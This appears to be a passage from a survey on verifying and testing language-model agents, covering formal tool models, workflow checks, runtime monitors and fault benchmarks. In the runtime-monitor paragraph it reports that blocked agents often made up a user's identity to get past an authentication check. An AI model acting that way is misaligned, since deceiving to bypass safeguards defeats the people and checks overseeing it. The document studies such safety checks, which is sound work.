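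The agent itself is also harder to explore. AJPF can look up an agent's beliefs and goals, and it abandons a branch when the agent returns to an earlier state. A language model has no list of beliefs to look up, and it rarely returns to an earlier state because its record of the conversation grows with every step. The same text can also lead to different actions, because the model's output is usually partly random.

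Verifiers therefore check something smaller, such as a plan the model wrote, the program that calls the model, or a single action before the agent carries it out. Verifiers still have to describe what the tools do or consult the tools directly.

### What the checks model and assume

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety requirements for these agents. They classify the studies by purpose, timing and formal method, and not by environment model, but their descriptions allow a comparison:

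| Approach | Model of the surroundings | Main assumption | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking a plan | A finite-state model, often written by a language model | The model matches the plan and the tools | Plans of about 5 to 30 actions |
| Checking a workflow before use | A graph of the permitted steps and tool calls | The agent cannot leave the graph | Every path through a fixed, finite graph |
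| Enforcing rules during a run | None, because the real tools respond | The rules express what the engineers meant | The next action or a short sequence |
| Predicting violations during a run | Probabilities learned from earlier runs | Future runs resemble earlier ones | An estimate of the risk |
| Asking a language model to review the plan | None | The reviewer is right | No formal guarantee |

In the first approach, the translation into a formal model is a weak point. One study had GPT-5 turn plans into graphs of states and then judge whether each plan met its requirement. The verdicts were accurate, but nobody verified that the graphs meant the same as the plans. Dantas and colleagues also cite a test in which GPT-4o described planning problems in the formal language PDDL. Its descriptions had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8%. They conclude that a proof about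 a wrong description gives false assurance. The test used an older model, and a PDDL problem describes a starting situation and a goal, not the effects of actions, so the figures are only indirect evidence about models of tools.

Checking a workflow avoids this translation if a tool can extract the graph from the program. AgentProof does this for four popular agent frameworks and takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. In a sample of 18 workflows, 55% failed a requirement about human approval. But most agents in use choose their steps as they run, so they have no complete graph to check in advance.

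AgentVerify, another system in the survey, lets the language model produce any output within a finite-state model of the surrounding program. This reverses the unconstrained environment by leaving the agent's outputs open instead of its inputs. Suppose a program sends a payment only after a person has approved it. If a check allows the language model to make any request at any time and finds no unapproved payment, the result holds for every language model used in the program, just as a pass with unconstrained percepts holds in every environment. But such a check cannot prove that the agent will ever finish a task, because an unconstrained language model may do nothing useful.

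To prove more, engineers need an assumption about the language model. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give each step of a workflow preconditions and postconditions, which a language model writes from the step's instructions. They assume that if the preconditions hold, the agent's language model can produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. The proof assistant Lean then verifies that earlier steps establish the preconditions of later ones. For example, a workflow fails this check if one step reads a data field that no earlier step creates.

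The assumption is only that a good result is possible, so passing the check does not show that the workflow will succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore also test the postconditions on actual runs. They warn that a workflow that fails the check may still produce correct answers. Still, the check seems to help engineers choose between workflows. On 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers, workflows that passed outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94% across five language models.

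Rules enforced during a run need no model of the tools, but they change the inputs the agent receives. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often made up a user's identity to get past the authentication check. An environment model in which every request succeeds would leave out these runs, because refusals are inputs too. Dantas and colleagues give the study's finding their lowest rating for certainty because it comes from a single study of two fairly small models.

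### A model of four tools

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example of a model of tools in *MANTRA*, which they use to build tests, not to prove agents correct. The MANTRA system reads a company's procedures and a list of tools, then generates tasks and automatic checks on the agent's tool calls.

The model consists of state variables and one transition relation for each tool:

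δₜ(x, x′, a)

This is true if calling tool t with arguments a can change the state from x to x′. In an example about buying computer equipment, the state has four true-or-false variables: the item is in stock, the agent has checked an older purchasing portal, a warehouse worker (a "picker") has the job of fetching the item, and a purchase order exists. The transition relations are:

| Tool | Precondition | Effect |
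|---|---|---|
| Check inventory | None | None |
| Check the older portal | None | The portal has been checked |
| Assign a picker | The item is in stock | A picker has the job |
| Create a purchase order | The item is not in stock, and the agent has checked the portal | An order exists |

A variable keeps its value unless a tool's effect mentions it. The rover's nine constraints lacked this assumption.

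A program translates each relation into logical constraints for the solver Z3. For the picker, the constraint at step i is:

tᵢ = assign_picker ⇒ (in_stockᵢ ∧ picker_assignedᵢ₊₁)

If the agent assigns a picker at step i, the item must be in stock at step i, and the picker must have the job at step i + 1. The program repeats these constraints for every tool at every step, up to 16 calls.

A language model writes the tool model and the checks separately, so that the solver can look for disagreements between them. The solver searches for a run that passes the checks but breaks a precondition in the tool model. Such a run means that the checks are too weak or the tool model is too strict. The solver also searches for a run that the tool model permits and only one check rejects. Here, the check may be too strict or the tool model too permissive. A language model decides what to repair, and the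 search starts again.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases in six domains and kept 285. They inspected every case that passed the automatic comparison and found none in which the language model had made the same mistake in both versions. However, both versions come from the same written procedures, and the comparison does not involve the real tools, so if the procedures describe a tool wrongly, the two versions can agree and both be wrong.

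### Missing and surplus transitions

Suppose engineers used these four relations as the environment model for verifying a purchasing agent. The preconditions express company rules, but the real purchasing system may accept an order that breaks them, such as one for an item already in stock. With the precondition in the environment model, no run would contain such an order, so every agent would pass, including one that ignored the rule. The environment model would guarantee the requirement, as in the traffic light example. To avoid this, the engineers should keep a precondition in the model only if the tool enforces it, and put the company's rules in the requirement.

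Even then, the verdict can depend on a single transition. Take an agent that checks the inventory and assigns a picker if the item is in stock. The requirement is that it never assigns a picker to an item that is out of stock. None of the four tools changes whether an item is in stock, so the agent passes. But in a busy warehouse, someone else might take the last item between the two calls. The engineers could add a transition that lets the stock change at any time, and the agent would then fail. Whether either verdict is right depends on the warehouse:

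| | Other people take items | Only the agent takes items |
|---|---|---|
| **Stock cannot change between calls** | False assurance, from a missing transition | Correct pass |
| **Stock can change between calls** | Correct failure | False negative, from a surplus transition |

The errors have the opposite effects on claims that something is possible. A transition missing from the model can make a feasible task look impossible, and an extra one can make an impossible task look feasible.

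### Test websites on which tasks are impossible

Engineers test language-model agents more often than they verify them, and a simulated test environment can have the same two errors. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites for training agents, in areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Each site had 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. For each task, they searched for a sequence of actions that would complete it, up to a maximum length.

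Only 48.6% of the tasks had such a sequence. On the others, a link might lead nowhere or a form might lack a submit button, so the site was missing a transition that the task needed. Even a perfect agent restricted to the same number of actions would have failed more than half the tasks, mostly because of the websites.

Zhang and colleagues combined fixed rules with several language-model reviewers to find and repair the defects. After three rounds of repair, 90.7% of the tasks were feasible, and the final figure was 94.8%. They also measured how often people completed the tasks:

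| Method of checking and repair | Defects per site | Feasible tasks | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One language-model reviewer | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

More tasks were feasible with fixed rules alone than on the original sites, but people completed fewer of them. The number of feasible tasks is therefore not enough to show that a site is usable.

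The websites could also have surplus transitions, such as an action that changes a database record it should not affect. To prevent this, each button that changes the database has a specification of when it may do so and which fields it may read or write. The simulator rejects any update that violates the specification. Without this safeguard, 93.9% of the tasks were still feasible, but the proportion of updates that broke the site's rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the success rate of an agent trained on the sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

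Repair makes the tasks feasible, but not necessarily realistic. Real websites have broken links, and real users ask for things that a site cannot do. An agent that trains only on feasible tasks gets no practice in recognising when a task is impossible and telling the user so.

### Tests in which every tool works

Many tests of tool use assume that each tool works as its documentation describes. This is an environment assumption, and an agent that does well under it may do badly when it is false. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built a benchmark called ToolBench-X to measure the difference. It has 1,106 tasks with 4,956 simulated tools. The researchers started with tools that worked and then introduced one of five kinds of fault, always leaving at least one way to reach the correct answer. The last column is the average success rate of the 12 language models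 they tested:

| Fault | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | A number arrives with a unit added | 58% |
| Specification drift | A field has a different name from the one in the documentation | 42% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out | 33% |
| Conflict between sources | Two tools give inconsistent results | 32% |
| Invocation error | Part of a correct request gets lost before it reaches the tool | 26% |

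The researchers gave each task only a fault that suited it, so some differences between the rows may come from the tasks. The best model tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 45.3%.

Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 of the tasks with and without faults, to separate the effect of the faults from the difficulty of the tasks. The models scored about 35 to 50 percentage points lower when the tools were faulty. A test with reliable tools would not have revealed this weakness, just as the constrained check did not reveal what the altered cruise control agent does with a reckless driver.

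The researchers then gave the models a second chance at the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised the scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of the fault raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 52% with extra rounds and 84% with the explanation. The models could therefore often work around a fault once they knew what it was, but had trouble identifying it on their own. After a tool call failed, they most often called the same tool again.

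ToolBench-X assumes that the environment always lets the agent reach a correct answer, so it does not test whether an agent stops and reports the problem when a service is down and there is no alternative.

### Judging whether simulated failures are realistic

Someone has to decide whether a failure in a simulated environment could happen in the real one, as with a counterexample from a model checker. Five reviewers, all with a doctorate or studying for one, spent 800 hours on the ToolBench-X tasks. They checked that each task had one correct answer, that the fault belonged to its stated category, and that an agent could still recover. They removed 144 of 1,250 candidate tasks and had others revised. These criteria establish that a task is fair but do not cover how often real services fail in the same way.

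Without knowing how often faults occur in real tasks, we cannot tell from the drop in scores how much performance agents lose in practice. Suppose a fault lowers an agent's success rate by 40 percentage points on the tasks it affects. If 5% of real tasks involve the fault, the agent's overall success rate falls by 2 points, but if half of them do, it falls by 20.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by starting from failures in recorded runs. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,687 suspected failures of coding agents, which read and edit a program's files and run its tests. For each suspect action, the researchers repeated the agent's earlier edits to reconstruct the files as they were just before it. Human annotators then judged whether the action had relied on a false assumption, such as that a missing file existed. The researchers discarded 167 cases because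 the assumption was true in the reconstructed files, and 12 because they could not recreate the conditions. This resembles replaying a counterexample on a detailed description of the environment, but it uses the actual software project instead of a description. The method works because a software project can be restored to an earlier state, which is rarely possible for a warehouse or a motorway.

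### Checking an action against the live system

Shan and colleagues used these cases to evaluate StateMirror, a program that checks a coding agent's assumptions just before each action. Unlike the monitors in the previous section, it derives the assumptions from the action itself. If φ(a) is the set of facts that action a relies on, and ψ(p, s) is the result of checking fact p in the current state s, the program looks for:

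H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

If this set contains anything, StateMirror warns the agent and names the false assumption. For example, an agent may propose a Python script that imports "DVC" from the package "dvc". The action assumes that the package exists and defines that name. StateMirror reads the package's files and finds that the package exists but does not define the name. It does not need to run the script, and it never changes the project.

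Mistakes like this are common. In 4,398 recorded runs, the researchers found 9,595 actions with a false assumption, about 8% of all actions. Most of the assumptions were about files, folders or the contents of Python packages, which a program can look up directly. Agents that recovered typically needed three more steps to do so.

The researchers compared StateMirror with other methods on 2,508 actions, of which 1,401 had a false assumption:

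| Method | False assumptions caught, of 1,401 | False alarms, of 1,107 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract assumptions and report them all without checking | 1,371 | 995 | 0.75 ms |
| Language-model judge (Qwen3.7 Plus) | 749 | 330 | 17.73 s |
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 1.50 ms |

Consulting the live system removed more than 90% of the false alarms, but 360 more invalid actions went undetected. As with Lahiri's counterexamples, a larger share of the warnings could be false in normal use, where fewer actions are invalid. However, the valid actions in the test all came from suspected failures, and ordinary actions may cause fewer false alarms.

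Shan and colleagues attribute about three quarters of StateMirror's 390 misses to assumptions that it failed to extract, such as those hidden in the arguments of a library function. When StateMirror cannot determine whether an assumption is true, it lets the action go ahead. This keeps false alarms low, but an action that triggers no warning may still fail. Some false alarms occur when an action creates a file and then uses it, because the file does not yet exist when StateMirror looks for it.

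In a trial on 79 programming tasks, the warnings reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did without them. StateMirror does not check whether an action is a good idea. If an agent proposes to delete an important file, the action's only assumption may be that the file exists, in which case StateMirror will give no warning.

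An assumption can also become false between the check and the action. This is unlikely for a coding agent that works alone on its own copy of a project. But a purchasing agent that checks the stock a millisecond before assigning a picker could still lose the last item to another buyer, unless the warehouse system reserves the item and assigns the picker in a single operation.
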